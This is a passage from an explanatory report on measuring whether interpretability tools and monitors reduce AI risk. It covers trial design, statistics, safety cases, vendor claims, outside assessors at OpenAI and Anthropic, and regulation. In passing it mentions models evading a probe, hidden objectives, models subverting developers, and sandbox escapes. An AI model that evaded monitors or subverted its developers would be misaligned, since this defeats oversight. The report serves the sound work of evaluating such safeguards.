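audits, where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with the tool. If the tool raises detection from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560 audits per group. If it raises detection to 70%, about 90 are enough. Trials of human teams are therefore likely to miss anything but a large benefit. AI agents can run thousands of audits, but they may use a tool much worse or much better than people do, and 16 audits of one model tell researchers less than single audits of 16 different models.

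Registered predictions can test a tool without planted flaws. Before release, a team with the tool and a team without it each give probabilities for the same 50 statements, such as "The assistant will recommend Ostrel over a better bid in at least 5% of hospital orders." An outsider keeps the forecasts, and six months later, reviewers who haven't seen them decide which statements came true. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

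If a developer believes a warning and fixes the flaw, the forecast will then look wrong. Reviewers can avoid this problem by testing an unrepaired copy of the model. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and a forecast submitted in advance is at least falsifiable. Along with the forecast, the developer could submit a list of the findings that would make it delay the release.

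Replaying a past incident takes fewer resources. A developer that has kept the transcript and the model's weights can run the text through the model again to recover the activations, then test a new tool on them. For the test to be fair, the people who built the tool must not have studied that failure, and they must set the alarm threshold before the replay. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the first condition. Replays also cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they leave out undetected failures, where a tool that reads activations might help most.

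Randomised monitoring is the only one of the five that measures harm directly. The company with the purchasing assistant could randomly choose half of the purchases on which Ostrel bids and let a monitor hold suspicious orders among them, while the monitor runs silently on the other half. Without the monitor, the company overpays on 5% of these orders. If the monitor halves that rate, the formula gives about 900 orders per group, so the test would take nine months at 200 purchases a month. The accountant can then compare the amounts overpaid in the two groups.

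The measured benefit may be too small if the purchasing officer sees the alerts and becomes warier of Ostrel in every order. Similarly, someone whose attempt at misuse is blocked can try again in a new conversation, so a developer should randomise by account. It would be wrong to switch off a working safeguard against weapons requests for a test. A developer can instead leave the existing safeguards on for everybody and add the new monitor for a random group, or randomise the order in which customers receive it.

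### Harms too rare to count

A trial needs to be much larger when the harm is rarer. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor halves that rate, a trial needs about 470,000 sessions per group to detect the difference, and reviewers have to find the 70 or so harmful sessions across both groups.

If no harm occurs in n independent trials, the true rate of harm is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If each trial has a chance p of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

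An auditor who raises no false alarms on 20 sound models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A developer that finds no harm in 10,000 test conversations can conclude that the rate of harmful conversations is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 30,000 in 100 million conversations. If reviewers would notice only half of the harms, that limit doubles to 60,000.

Measuring the risk of catastrophe by counting catastrophes would take an impractical number of releases. A developer would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show that each release has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one. To detect that a tool halves a risk of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 47,000 releases with the tool and as many without it, and should expect about 70 catastrophes in total.

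Counting conversations instead of releases doesn't solve the problem. A million conversations with one model all use the same weights, so they are closer to one trial than to a million when testing whether that model has a hidden objective.

Developers have to measure more common outcomes that could lead to a catastrophe, such as sandbox escapes, unauthorised access, and how long it takes somebody to stop an agent after its first bad action. Such intermediate outcomes can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Fewer alerts from a probe could be just as misleading if training has taught the model to evade the probe. Unauthorised access is a better outcome to count, because investigators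 can confirm it from server logs without relying on the tool under test.

Only an argument can connect these events to catastrophic risk. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). It treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

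Apollo Research evaluates models for signs of deception, and its plan for assessing OpenAI could serve as an outline for such a case. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

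An interpretability tool could help most with that last question, since models can do some reasoning without writing it down. A reviewer can test how much a safety case depends on the tool by removing the interpretability evidence and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the tool has added at most some confidence. Otherwise, the developer needs to show how often the tool misses the problem in models of that kind.

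### Questions for a vendor

Suppose a vendor offers a monitor to the company with the purchasing assistant and claims, "Our platform looks inside your AI agents and stops 96% of deception before it reaches your business." The buyer can ask six questions about this claim, or any other claim about an interpretability tool. The vendor's claim and answers are invented.

| Question | Vendor's answer | What the buyer can conclude |
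| --- | --- | --- |
| Which risk? | Statements that the agent represents as false | If the assistant represents Ostrel as the better supplier, there may be no lie to detect |
| Which model and traffic? | One open model, which testers told to lie in 50 staged conversations | The result may not carry over to another model or to real orders |
| Against what baseline? | A language model that read the agent's written reasoning caught 45 of the 50 lies | Most of the benefit is available without the tool |
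| With what error rates? | The tool flagged 48 of the 50 lies and 2% of honest actions | The 96% is uncertain, and false alarms could be a serious burden |
| Leading to what action? | An email alert, about four minutes after the agent acts | The tool stops nothing, and the order has already gone out |
| Checked by whom? | The vendor's engineers, who chose the threshold on the same 50 conversations | The 96% is probably too high |

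With only 50 lies, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%, even if the engineers had chosen the threshold fairly. False alarms are the bigger problem. If one action in 5,000 is deceptive, a million actions include 200 deceptive ones. The tool flags 192 of those and about 20,000 honest actions, so only about one alert in 105 points to a deceptive action.

The buyer should also ask which lies each method missed. The language model missed five and the tool missed two, so the tool caught at least three of those five and may have caught all of them. Running both would raise detection from 90% to between 96% and 100% in this staged test. That could be worth paying for if the assistant handles expensive orders and somebody has time to read the alerts.

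The vendor has evidence about known cases, with a rough comparison to a baseline. To get evidence of reduced harm, the buyer could ask the vendor to hold suspicious orders instead of sending emails, and then run the randomised trial on its own purchases.

### Outsiders at OpenAI

A company that uses a model only through its developer's service can't read the activations, so it has to rely on the developer or on someone the developer gives access. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors": Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce.

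Goodfire's work is the most relevant to interpretability, but it would be weak independent evidence that the tools reduce risk. Its researchers will use the company's platform to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire sells the tool, so somebody else should judge whether it helped.

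Goodfire's commercial ties complicate this further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run, and that OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

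METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. This could provide the comparison that Goodfire's work lacks. If Goodfire examined the same run, and both groups recorded their findings before comparing them, the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed. Suppose METR finds 20 problems, Goodfire finds 10, and five are the same. Goodfire has found a quarter of METR's problems. If it has also found a quarter of all problems, there are about 40 in total, and about 15 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would be too low if both groups mostly found the obvious problems.

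Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders would need this kind of access to establish whether an interpretability finding changed a decision.

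These arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

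OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security weakness, but when the finding is that a monitor doesn't work, a delay also leaves customers relying on the monitor for longer.

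### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for a METR team. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

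Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Lack of access to the architecture might restrict any interpretability work METR wanted to do itself, especially circuit tracing, which requires knowing how a model's parts connect. METR could still check which findings reached the people who approved a release and what they did about them.

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier project separate from the embedded arrangement, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help other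 companies speed up. If METR reported that an interpretability tool had changed a release decision and Anthropic redacted the examples, readers would similarly have to trust METR's judgement.

Time is another limit. METR staff and an outside researcher spent only six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one investigator described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Repeating an interpretability study with new prompts and a proper baseline would probably take an assessor weeks.

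The developers also choose their assessors, and some pay them. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

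### What the rules require

Neither the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law requires developers to prove that interpretability reduces risk. Developers can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should run rigorous evaluations and, in most cases, use independent external evaluators. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms. Developers can add interpretability evidence, but they can also meet the code with behavioural tests.

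California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify the assessment methods. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly exaggerated what its interpretability tools had ruled out could therefore break the law, but the rule doesn't cover a company that only sells such tools.

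Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, comes closer to requiring interpretability evidence, because Anthropic plans to use interpretability tools in future alignment assessments. But the company hasn't set a minimum detection rate or specified how much better the tools must perform than behavioural testing.

The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that the US government could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. It also mentions a proposal for a working group on interpretability standards at NIST, the American standards institute, but says standard metrics may be premature. Even without standard metrics, a disclosure rule could require each developer to report the tool's results on known flaws, the results of the best alternative method, and any decision that the tool changed.
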